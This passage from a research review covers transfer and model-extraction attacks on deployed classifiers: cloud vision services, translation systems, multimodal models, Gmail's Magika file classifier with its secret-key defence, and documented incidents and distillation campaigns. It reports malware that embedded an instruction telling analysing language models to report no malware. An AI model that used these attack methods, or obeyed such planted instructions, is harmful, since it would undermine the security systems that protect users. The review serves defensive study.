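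Other conclusions held at least partly. Single-step gradient attacks transferred better than multi-step ones, as in the laboratory, although they also make larger changes to the picture overall. Match rates for targeted attacks were low but clearly above zero, whereas earlier work had found that such attacks almost never transfer. It is hard to tell how many of the matches are due to the attack without knowing how often the services return the target labels for unaltered pictures.

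How the shadow model was trained had small, inconsistent effects. Pretraining lowered misclassification of objects by 1.8 points but raised the match rate by 2.0 points. Laboratory studies disagree about adversarial training; here it raised misclassification of objects by 1.0 point and lowered misclassification of faces by 1.6 to 2.1 points. Mao and colleagues infer that "similarity" between a shadow model and a target is hard to define. In the deepfake study, pretraining helped when both models had the same kind of pretraining, but an attacker doesn't know how a cloud model was pretrained.

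For objects, differences between the services explained about 64% of the variation in misclassification, and the choice of attack method another 24%. The shadow model's pretraining, data and depth together explained about 1%. The shadow model may still matter, since the study compared only small public networks fine-tuned on ten classes, and perhaps none of them was much like the targets.

### Copying a cloud model for a few dollars

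Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used model extraction in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, unlike Mao and colleagues. They copied four models through the paid interfaces of Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. Azure trained two of the models on public data that the researchers uploaded. Clarifai had trained the other two on its own data. One sorts pictures into five classes for content moderation, and the other flags pictures unsuitable for a workplace.

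One method reduces the number of labels the attacker has to buy. The shadow model first learns from unlabelled pictures which ones look alike. The attacker then buys labels only for the pictures the shadow model is least certain about.

| Target | Classes | Queries | Cost | Best fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, unsuitable pictures | 2 | 1,800 | $2.16 | 95.1% |
| Clarifai, moderation | 5 | 960 | $1.15 | 85.1% |
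| Azure, flowers | 17 | 1,500 | $3.00 | 50.0% |
| Azure, traffic signs | 43 | 4,000 | $8.00 | 47.2% |

Fidelity falls as the number of classes rises. Guessing between two classes would agree with the target about half the time, so 95.1% agreement is less impressive than it looks. But the method clearly helped. After 360 queries, the copy agreed with Clarifai's two-class model on 84.1% of test pictures, compared with 48.5% for a copy trained on randomly chosen queries.

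Zhao and colleagues did not report attacking the live services with these copies. They measured transfer only on targets they had trained themselves, so the 95.1% shows that a commercial model can be copied cheaply, but not that adversarial examples made on the copy would fool the original.

In the local tests, two copies with similar fidelity produced adversarial examples that transferred at very different rates. The copies were made with the same method and had fidelities of 76.4% and 74.5% after 2,000 queries. At a perturbation budget of 0.06 (about 15/255), adversarial examples from the first copy fooled its target 82.6% of the time, while those from the second succeeded only 32.8% of the time. The attacker built the first copy with the target's own training images and the second with unrelated images. The tasks also differed, so the gap has more than one possible cause.

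### Imitating translation services

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied live translation services and used the copies to craft adversarial examples against the originals. They had Google, Bing and Systran translate about 4.5 million English sentences into German, and trained a copy of each system on the translations. They estimated that the data for a copy could cost as little as $10.

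The copies translated almost as well as the originals. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference, Google scored 32.0 and its copy 31.5. The other two copies also came within 0.6 points of their originals.

The researchers then used the copies to craft two kinds of adversarial sentence. For the first, they changed a few words so that a chosen word in the translation became its opposite. Of the sentences that worked on the copy, 22.0% also worked on Google, 12.0% on Bing and 23.0% on Systran. For the second, they replaced as much of a sentence as they could with gibberish while keeping its translation, so that an input that looks meaningless could produce a threat. These worked on Google 17.5% of the time, on Bing 14.5% and on Systran 11.0%. All six rates count only inputs that had already worked on the copy, so they can't be compared with the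 raw error in the image studies.

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether copying Google's system made attacks more likely to transfer. They trained a model of the same design as their copy on public translations, without querying Google, and used it to craft attacks on Google. These transferred 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks crafted on the copy. This comparison on a live service is rare and useful because it separates the benefit of extraction from what any competent shadow model would provide.

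Other attacks used a single phrase that disrupts almost any sentence. With one such phrase added, Systran's translations scored 5.46 BLEU against its translations of the original sentences. With random additions of the same length, they scored about 60, so extra text alone does not explain the effect. When a different phrase was added, Bing left that phrase and everything after it out of the translation in 76 of 100 cases.

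The researchers reported the flaws to all three companies, along with a possible defence. In this defence, the operator generates 100 alternative translations of each sentence and returns one that is still accurate but pushes a copy's training in the wrong direction. On a local system, the strongest version cut transfer from 38% to 27%, but it made translations slower and slightly worse. Two models trained on separate halves of the same data had a transfer rate of 11.5%, so protecting the answers cannot be expected to eliminate transfer.

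### Altered pictures and multimodal models

Since 2025, many field tests have targeted multimodal models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text. Most of these models process pictures with an image encoder. The attacker uses public encoders as shadow models and alters a picture so that these encoders represent it much like a second, unrelated picture. The attack succeeds if the commercial model describes the altered picture as if it were the second one.

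*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) and *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) used nearly the same test. Both used 1,000 pairs of pictures and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The commercial model described the altered picture and the second picture in each pair, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating of about 0.5 or more counted as success.

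| Commercial model | Yuan's attack | Jia's attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.9% | |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | 81.2% |

These are targeted attacks, which makes the rates striking next to the match rates of 3% to 10% on the cloud vision services. But the success test is looser than matching a label. The instructions to GPT-4o give 0.5 to 0.7 for the same subject with "different perspectives or missing details", and the rates depend heavily on where the researchers set the threshold. Yuan and colleagues reported four:

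| Required similarity | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% |

The attacker can often change the main subject the model identifies, but can rarely make it describe the picture as it would describe the second one. A threshold of 0.3 is too low to be informative. On Gemma-3-27B, an open model, four older attacks that almost never worked elsewhere passed that threshold on 54% to 68% of pictures, probably because the ratings on that model were high to begin with.

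The success rate also depends on the perturbation budget and the number of shadow models. Yuan and colleagues tested 100 pairs on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The average success rate was 4.0% at a budget of 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. With one shadow encoder instead of three, success at 16/255 fell from 43% to 6% on GPT-5.4 and from 82% to 23% on Claude. Letting the commercial models reason before answering changed the rates by less than 3 percentage points, which suggests that the error arises before the reasoning starts.

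Jia and colleagues also applied six standard defences, such as compression and filtering, to the altered pictures before sending them. The attack's average success on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to between 58.7% and 80.3%, depending on the defence. The 85.5% comes from a test of 100 pairs, while the average for the same models on all 1,000 pairs was 75.0%. The researchers had also used 100 pairs to choose the attack's settings by comparing results on these commercial models. An attacker who sends each picture only once cannot tune the attack this way and might do somewhat worse.

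Other studies measure success differently. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) used a public model to score how well a description still fit the picture. Its attack succeeded 67.7% of the time on Claude 3.5 and 67.5% on GPT-4o, averaged over a range of score thresholds. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) asked the commercial model whether an altered picture and caption matched, and found the small GPT-5 models harder to fool than the small GPT-4.1 models.

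Newer models are not always harder to fool. In Jia's tests, the attack worked less often on GPT-5.6 Sol than on GPT-5.5, but more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Nearly all these rates were measured through APIs. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) adds examples from the browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. The examples show that the attack can still work after an ordinary upload, but they don't measure how often this happens.

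### Moving targets and missing failures

A company can change or withdraw a service at any time, so a field result applies only to the service as it was when tested. Wallace and colleagues, for example, state that their attacks worked as of April 2020. Nobody can repeat the cloud vision tests on the same models unless the providers have kept them. Tests on named model versions are easier to repeat. Yuan and Jia each tested an older attack, M-Attack-V2, and got 37.9% and 38.3% on GPT-5.4, and 62.9% and 63.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results agree closely even though the two groups used different numbers of encoders, which suggests that the measurements are reliable.

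Results against commercial services are hard to explain because researchers can't see how the services work internally. If an altered picture fails to fool a service, the service's model may have different weaknesses from the shadow model, or the service may have resized, compressed or filtered the picture first. Mao and colleagues had to use a local model to test whether larger target gradients make transfer easier, and found that they did.

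The same problem makes contradictory results hard to resolve. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found Claude 4.5 the most robust of the commercial models it tested, whereas Yuan and colleagues had their highest success rates on Claude 4.6. The model may have changed between versions, or the two attacks may work better against different encoders.

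Published studies also under-report failures. A group whose attack does not work on a commercial service has little to publish, and most of the multimodal studies introduce a new attack that beats earlier ones. The low success rates that do get published are mostly for older attacks used for comparison, and even those rates depend on the set-up. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, AdvDiffVLM succeeded 1.0% of the time in Yuan's tests, which held it to the common perturbation budget of 16/255, and 27.7% of the time in Jia's, which did not.

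## A case study of the file classifier used in Gmail

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested Magika, the classifier Gmail uses to identify the types of attached files. All ten researchers worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and seven had co-written the paper that introduced Magika. The Gmail team gave permission in advance. The researchers fooled Magika by changing a few bytes per file, measured how much several defences hindered the attack, and helped Google deploy the one that worked best.

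### Why a routing error matters

Running the most thorough malware detectors on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail scans files in stages. A fast check first looks for known signs of malware. If it finds none, a router identifies the file's type, such as PDF or JavaScript, and sends the file to a specialised scanner for that type. Gmail uses Magika as a router alongside more traditional ones.

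An attacker who fools Magika, which routes files to specialised scanners, doesn't need to fool the scanner for the file's true type. If Magika classifies a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the file may go to a scanner that is poor at finding malicious PDFs, so the system can fail even when every scanner works as designed.

Gmail relied on the file classifier Magika because it was accurate. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Magika* that the classifier sent several million files a day to Microsoft Office scanners that would otherwise not have examined them. The model reads only 1,536 bytes of a file (512 each from the start, middle and end) and computes a probability for each of 113 file types. Its builders trained it on 24 million files from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, and warned that attackers could use the published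 model to find small changes that would fool it.

### An attack with the deployed weights

When the study began, Gmail used the same weights that Google had published. Nasr and colleagues confirmed this by sending files through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the public model's. An attacker could therefore download an exact copy of the target and run a white-box attack on it.

The attack uses the copy's gradient to find the bytes that most affect the output, tries other values for them, and keeps the change that most increases the loss. The perturbation budget limits the number of bytes changed, but not how much each value can change. Nasr and colleagues tested the attack on 1,130 files, ten of each type. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of the files when they ignored whether the altered files would still open.

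They then required the files to remain valid and keep their original function, and tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with 13 changed bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads, and on every file with more changes.

The 90% figure is the rate at which Magika misclassified files, and Gmail might deliver malware at a much lower rate. The attack counts as a success whenever Magika assigns the wrong type, but a file mistaken for another Office format, for instance, might still go to a suitable scanner. The 1,130 files were also probably harmless, because they came from Magika's test set, and Magika's builders had excluded VirusTotal files that any antivirus engine flagged.

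To test the whole system, Nasr and colleagues altered one malicious PDF and sent it to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. This shows that a routing attack can contribute to a failure of the whole system, but one delivery is not enough to estimate a success rate.

### Retraining with a new seed

The simplest fix is to retrain the model with a new seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, and keep the new weights private.

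To test this and other repairs, Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows Magika's architecture and training code and can train shadow models on similar data. They collected 20 million files from GitHub and VirusTotal for this purpose. With one shadow model that differed from the target only in its seed and data order, the attack succeeded 35% of the time when it changed ten bytes. They compare this with 90% for the white-box attack, but that attack had already reached 90% at five bytes, so the real drop may be larger.

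An attacker can recover much of the loss by training more shadow models and looking for changes that fool all of them. Even one additional model helped noticeably, and with enough models the attack worked nearly as well as the white-box attack.

### Why ensembles of shadow models help

An ensemble attack follows the gradient of the average loss across several shadow models. What the models have in common adds up, while their individual quirks partly cancel out. Suppose every model's gradient has length 1 and any two models, including the target, have a gradient alignment of a. The average gradient of N shadow models then has an alignment with the target of

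a / √(a + (1 − a)/N).

| Number of shadow models | Alignment with the target if a = 0.25 | Alignment with the target if a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 512 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The alignment cannot exceed √a, however many models the attacker trains. Ensembles are therefore much more useful when the models already have something in common than when they have almost nothing in common. This is only a rough guide for Magika, because changing a byte can be a large jump rather than a small step along a gradient.

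*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) introduced ensemble methods for crafting adversarial examples that transfer. Examples crafted with existing methods almost never made the target model give the attacker's chosen label, but a large proportion of those crafted on ensembles did. Examples made this way also fooled Clarifai's commercial image classifier.

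A different group, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), increased the ensemble from 1 to 64 public image classifiers in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the rate at which targets gave the attacker's chosen label rose with the logarithm of the number of classifiers, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The trend also held for two adversarially trained targets and four systems that clean up images before classifying them. It must eventually level off because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

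When the researchers averaged the gradients of a large ensemble of normally trained models, the gradients largely cancelled out and the attack stalled. They avoided this with a method that favours directions on which the models agree.

### A different architecture

Google could also give the private model a different architecture from the published one. Nasr and colleagues found that when the architectures differed, an attacker with only the published model had to change more bytes and succeeded less often. This agrees with the deepfake study, in which a shared backbone made transfer easier.

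The attacker can respond by training shadow models with varied architectures. Nasr and colleagues randomly varied the number and size of the layers and kept only designs with at least 95% test accuracy. Transfer improved as the ensemble grew, but they say this method cannot guarantee success against a defender with substantial computing resources.

### Hidden preprocessing

Magika's preprocessing passes three slices of the file to the network, so the defender can secretly change where each slice starts and how long it is. Nasr and colleagues kept the total length at 1,536 bytes but moved the slices by up to a few hundred bytes. An attacker who uses the published positions may then change bytes that the target model doesn't receive, or receives at a different position.

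This greatly reduced transfer from a single shadow model. But when the attacker trained up to 4,096 models with randomly chosen slices, the success rate rose above 90%. Changes that worked for many possible positions usually worked for the real ones too, so the attacker did not have to find the exact positions.

An attacker who can query the target needs fewer shadow models. In a second version of the attack, the researchers sent test files to the target to narrow down the likely positions, then trained shadow models only on those. This still took more resources than an ordinary transfer attack. The defence is vulnerable because there are relatively few plausible ways to slice a file, so an attacker can cover them by sampling.

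### Adversarial training against transfer

For adversarial training, Nasr and colleagues used the public model to craft altered files, then trained a private model to classify both the altered and the original files correctly. They tried limits of 5, 10 and 15 changed bytes. The private model resisted small attacks better, but the attack's success rate approached 100% once the attacker changed more bytes than the model had seen changed in training.

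The defence also reduced Magika's accuracy on unaltered files, from 99% to 97% with a training budget of 10 bytes and to below 90% with 15. Gmail's scanner processes hundreds of billions of files a week, so a loss of two percentage points could mean billions of extra mistakes. The exact number would depend on which types of file people send, because the test set, unlike real e-mail, has about equal numbers of most types. An attacker could also train shadow models in the same way, so Nasr and colleagues did not pursue the defence further.

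Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, had more success with a similar defence for images. They trained a classifier on adversarial examples from three or four public models, chosen to cover different kinds of training. They then attacked it using 24 public models and 11 methods, and reported the result for the most damaging combination. On ImageNet, the defended classifier was about 62% accurate under attack, compared with 36% for the best classifier with standard adversarial training. The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by only about two percentage points.

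*PubDef* assumes that the attacker will not train or fine-tune a model, because suitable data are unavailable or the effort isn't worthwhile. That assumption does not fit Magika, because its training code is public and its training files came from sources that others can use. *PubDef* is better suited to targets whose main threat is downloaded models.

### Gradient unpairing

The defences so far make the private model differ from the public one and leave the effect on gradients to chance. Gradient unpairing reduces their alignment directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, developed it for companies that publish a small version of a model for phones and keep a larger version on their servers. They fine-tune the public model with the loss

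classification loss + λ × gradient similarity,

where λ determines how heavily training penalises similarity to the private model.

On CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues measured how much a transfer attack reduced the private model's accuracy, as a share of the reduction from a direct attack. Unpairing lowered this share from 100% to 9%, while the public model's accuracy fell only from 92% to 91%. For compressed models trained on ImageNet, the best version lowered the share only from 100% to 91%.

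Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned Magika for ten rounds of training so that its public and private versions would differ. This hardly changed its accuracy, and attacks built on the public version alone transferred less well. They then assumed that the attacker knows about the defence and fine-tunes the public model in the same way to make more versions. With enough of these versions in an ensemble, the attacker needed to change far fewer bytes to reach 90% success.

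Unpairing changes only the model that the defender publishes, so it cannot control the gradients of models that the attacker trains.

### The deployed defence

Nasr and colleagues then used hidden preprocessing to try to make gradients dissimilar. Before a file's bytes reach the network, the defended Magika scrambles them with a secret key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so the 1,536 bytes form 96 blocks. A round combines a block with the key, replaces its bytes with other values and mixes the results.

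The network trains on bytes scrambled with its own key, so it learns what each file type looks like in scrambled form. It can do this because identical blocks always produce identical scrambled blocks, which preserves recurring patterns such as a standard file header. Making each scrambled block depend on the blocks before it greatly reduced Magika's usefulness, probably because this destroys those patterns.

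An attacker can train shadow models with other keys but does not know the target's key. Suppose that changing one byte of a PDF makes a shadow model classify it as a program. Under the target's key, the same change produces different scrambled values, which the target's network is not especially likely to classify as a program. The attacker therefore learns little from a shadow model about which changes will fool the target.

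If this explanation is right, models with different keys have very low gradient alignment, although Nasr and colleagues don't report measuring it. Low alignment would also explain why a large ensemble helps so little. In the table above, when any two models have an alignment of 0.01, even 512 shadow models reach only 0.09. The attacker also cannot cover every possible key, because AES has at least 2¹²⁸ of them.

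To test the defence, the researchers trained 512 shadow models with different keys, seeds and samples of data, and crafted changes to fool all of them together. With 50 bytes changed, the attack succeeded on only about 20% of files. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer, because large numbers of random changes can also make the defended model fail. Subtracting the success rate of 50 random changes, as Nassiri and colleagues did for network traffic, would show how much of the 20% depends on the shadow models.

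Other researchers had proposed secret keys for this purpose. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed preprocessing inputs with a key, following the standard cryptographic principle that a system should remain secure when everything except the key is public. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) scrambled images in blocks, much as Magika now scrambles files. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) cites evidence that some key-based defenses reduce transfer between models with different keys, even when the models share an architecture.

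A key does not always block transfer. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao et al., 2019) puts keys inside image classifiers instead of in the preprocessing. Under one strong attack on CIFAR-10, a target whose key differed from the shadow model's was 20.6% accurate, compared with 15.0% for a target without keys. The keys were more useful for detection, flagging 95.5% of the altered images in that test.

### Costs and limits of the defence

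One round of AES adds less than a microsecond per file, while Magika takes about 5.8 milliseconds per file when it processes files in bulk. The main drawback is lower accuracy. Nasr and colleagues say that one round has little effect on accuracy, but additional rounds reduce it significantly. They suspect that the scrambling does little harm to Magika's accuracy because file types differ so much, and that it might do more harm on harder tasks.

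The protection depends on keeping the key and the private weights secret, since an attacker who has both can run a white-box attack. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* warns that an attacker who can see the scrambled data could discover the key or train a substitute for the scrambling step. Nasr and colleagues tested an attack that uses queries to narrow down the hidden slices, but report no similar attempt to recover the AES key.

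The defence is also designed to stop only transfer attacks. According to Nasr and colleagues, a direct search that queries the target many times succeeds more often, and examples crafted on entirely unrelated models might still transfer.

A 50-byte limit on changes is useful for comparing defences, but real attackers do not have to follow it. They only need the malware to keep working, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a motivated attacker could change many more bytes.

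### What a real attacker would need

The ensemble attacks require a lot of computing. The original Magika took 6 days and 21 hours to train on one consumer graphics card, in 30 passes through the data. At that rate, training 512 shadow models would take one card almost ten years, and training the 4,096 used against the hidden slices would take 77 years. An attacker could save time by training each model for fewer passes, since accuracy was already high after the first few. A single pass for each of 512 models would take one card about four months, and using many cards in parallel would shorten this further. A well-funded group could manage it, but it is a large effort to fool one component.

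The attacker also needs similar training data. Magika is unusually exposed in this respect because its builders described how they collected files from GitHub and VirusTotal, and Nasr and colleagues followed the same method. They did not test the attack with less or different data, so their results may not apply to a classifier trained on files that only its operator has.

The altered file must still work. In the white-box tests, this requirement raised the number of changed bytes needed for 90% success from 5 to 13. The transfer tests covered all 113 file types, but the method for keeping files valid covered only seven formats, so the transfer rates were apparently measured without this requirement. An attacker who needs a working file would probably succeed less often.

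Finally, the file must get past Gmail's other filters, which include signature checks and rules about file names. The researchers got their one malicious PDF past these filters, but they note that the steps involved could make a recipient less likely to open it.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the open-source version gives an attacker no advantage when a defence like theirs is in place. Their experiment doesn't fully establish this, because they didn't test an attacker who lacks the published code and weights for comparison. It does show that an attacker who knows the whole training procedure and trains hundreds of models gains little without the key.

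Google has continued to publish Magika while using a different model in Gmail. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) introduced a public version that recognises more than 200 file types, so the success rates measured on the 113-type model may not hold for the new version.

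## Incident reports and operators' accounts

Researchers have used shadow models to fool commercial image classifiers, translation services and the file classifier in Gmail. There is much less evidence that criminals do the same. Recorded attacks on deployed classifiers mostly used simpler methods, and the large-scale copying of language models since late 2024 appears to have had a purpose other than creating adversarial examples.

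### Do real attackers compute gradients?

At a research seminar on machine learning security in July 2022, several attendees from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue for this view in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, saying that attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

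Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. They also got data from a security company that runs a deep-learning detector for phishing pages. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which the company's experts had to check by hand. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data.

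The researchers published screenshots of 100 "evasive" phishing pages they had examined. MITRE's record of the incident lists eleven tricks. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 cases), blurring the logo (23) and cropping it (20). Anyone with an image editor can do these things without a shadow model.

This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but attacks that take more effort may be more common than the sample suggests, because it contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. If an attacker had used a good shadow model to make a page look clearly harmless to the detector, the page would not have been in the sample.

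Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detection system, where an attacker has to get past several layers. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as those that need many queries, and few events reach the deep learning models at the bottom. The system's response is also delayed and depends on several layers, so an attacker can't easily tell which one caught them. An adversarial example that fools one model may therefore still not get past the system. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

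*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites the earlier work and adds no new incident data. It also argues that a real attacker can't see the deployed model's gradients. That is a good objection to white-box attacks, but it doesn't apply to transfer attacks, which use the gradients of the attacker's own model.

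### When cheap methods stop working

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose whichever method achieves their goal with the fewest resources. As long as blurring a logo gets a phishing page past the detector, training a shadow model is a waste of time. If the operator retrains the detector to recognise blurred logos, the attacker has to find another method, and a transfer attack may then be the one that takes the fewest resources. Transfer attacks may therefore be rare now partly because simpler methods still work well. This argument is logically sound, but there is no documented case of an attacker making the switch.

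An attacker can also use a shadow model without computing gradients. Nasr and colleagues point out that someone attacking a file classifier could try random changes and keep the best ones. On a shadow model, the extra trials take computing time but require no queries to the target. Evidence that attackers don't compute gradients therefore doesn't quite show that they avoid shadow models.

### Exercises and incidents

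MITRE labels each case in its ATLAS catalogue as an exercise, which is usually a test by researchers or a company's own security team, or as an incident. These are some of the cases that involve evading a classifier or an identity check:

| Case | MITRE's label | Model the attacker used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint's e-mail filter, 2019 | Exercise | Copy trained on the filter's scores | Malicious e-mails got safer scores |
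| Internal Microsoft Azure service, 2020 | Exercise | The target model itself, stolen by the testers | Altered inputs worked on the live service |
| Commercial face identification service, 2020 | Exercise | Shadow model trained on public data | A printed pattern caused targeted misidentification |
| Kaspersky's malware classifier, 2021 | Exercise | Shadow models trained on labels from Kaspersky's systems | Most altered malware evaded the classifier |
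| ID.me identity checks, 2020–2021 | Incident | None | Dozens of false benefit claims approved |
| Phishing-page detector, 2022 | Incident | None known | One component fooled, but others flagged the pages |
| "Skynet" malware prototype, 2025 | Incident | None known | No effect on the models tested |

In all four cases where someone crafted inputs on their own model or a stolen one, the attack was an exercise. In the ID.me case, a man put photos of himself in wigs on forged driving licences, then wore the matching wig in each selfie that ID.me compared with the licence. He collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. The face matcher may have worked correctly, since both pictures showed the same man.

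The Skynet prototype contained an instruction for any language model analysing it to report no malware. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that this didn't work on the models they tried. Still, it shows that at least one malware author has tried to evade AI detectors with a written instruction.

### Proofpoint's exposed scores

Proofpoint's filter wrote its model's scores into e-mail headers. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent many e-mails through the filter and collected the scores. They trained a neural network to predict one of these scores from the words in each message, ignoring word order. That score ran from about 1 to 999, with higher values for safer e-mails.

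They then searched the copy offline for words that raised or lowered the score, and used what they learned to write malicious e-mails that the real filter scored as safer. They presented the work in September 2019. The weakness is now listed as CVE-2019-20634 in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

This is the clearest documented case of extraction followed by transfer against a commercial security product. However, MITRE doesn't give a success rate or compare the chosen words with guessed ones, so it is hard to tell how much the copy helped. Removing the scores from the headers would have made copying harder, but an attacker could still have learned by checking which e-mails arrived.

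### Kaspersky's test of its own classifier

MITRE describes the target of the 2021 exercise as one of Kaspersky's antimalware models. Kaspersky says it built a network "similar to our product model", so the test was closer to a laboratory experiment than MITRE's description suggests. The team trained the network on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. The network detected about 60% of the malware at a threshold that allowed one false alarm per 100,000 clean files.

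The attack added new sections to a program without changing the existing ones, which usually keeps the program working. With full access to the network, it hid about 89% of the malicious files.

For the transfer attack, Kaspersky assumed a common arrangement in which software on the customer's computer extracts a file's features and a cloud server classifies them. An attacker can learn which features matter by taking the software apart and get labels by scanning files. The team gathered files that the original network had not trained on and labelled them both with the full product and with the network alone. They trained shadow models with different numbers and sizes of layers. Attacks built on these models worked about as well as the direct attack, and sometimes better, but needed more steps.

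The attacker would have to repeat this work for each file. Adding the same averaged section to every file hid only 17% of the malware, and using several such sections hid 25% to 30%. The experiments also simplified how added text would change the features, but Kaspersky says this made almost no difference.

Kaspersky says that fooling the network would not by itself get malware past its products, which also use other models, detection rules and human analysts. The test doesn't measure how often an altered file would get past all of these.

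The team had little success with defences. Neither training a second network on the first one's scores nor adding noise to the training data stopped the attack. They also tried scoring each file several times while randomly switching off parts of the network, because altered files tend to get more variable scores. This flagged about half of the altered malware and about 10% of the unaltered malware. The comparison left out clean files, for which false alarms matter most. Kaspersky also discusses networks in which added content can only raise the malware score. These would block this attack, though an attacker might try removing or rewriting content instead.

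### Skill and coding agents

Few researchers have measured how much money or working time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, of which 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three included a cost in dollars, and none included people's time.

A 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector ranked teams only by the number of queries they used, which hid how long they took. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

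Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, could reduce the time and skill needed for a transfer attack, since much of the work is ordinary programming, such as collecting a model's answers, training a network on them and running a published attack method. An agent might also help an attacker reverse-engineer a product like Kaspersky's to find the features its model uses. It would help less with getting suitable data or access to the target.

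That is a conjecture, and the documented exercises can't test it because they took place between 2019 and 2021, before such agents were available. A direct test would be to give equally skilled people the same local target, let half of them use an agent, and compare how long each group takes and how often it succeeds.

### Copying language models at scale

Model extraction has been reported outside research on a very large scale, unlike evasion with a shadow model. According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that they had been victims of distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MITRE lists the Claude campaigns as an incident and names three Chinese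 companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

The US government made the same accusation in April. In a memo, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, gave more detail in a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since at least late 2024. Some of the details are doubtful, because the agencies say DeepSeek's copying took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

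The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique. They object to its use on an industrial scale to extract restricted capabilities, and they say this extraction is the core of the six companies' development strategy.

### What operators could notice

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, by Anthropic's figures. A busy customer could send that many, so an operator checking accounts one at a time might have missed much of the campaign. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the companies spread their requests across the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide who the user is. When one route was blocked, their software switched to another.

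The agencies advise operators to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. They also recommend comparing records across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers. Finally, they recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, although they say the companies already check answers for such countermeasures.

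These signs are less useful against someone copying a small classifier. Zhao and colleagues copied commercial image models with 4,000 queries or fewer. That is too little traffic to stand out by volume, so an operator would have to look at the queries themselves.

### Copying capability is a different aim

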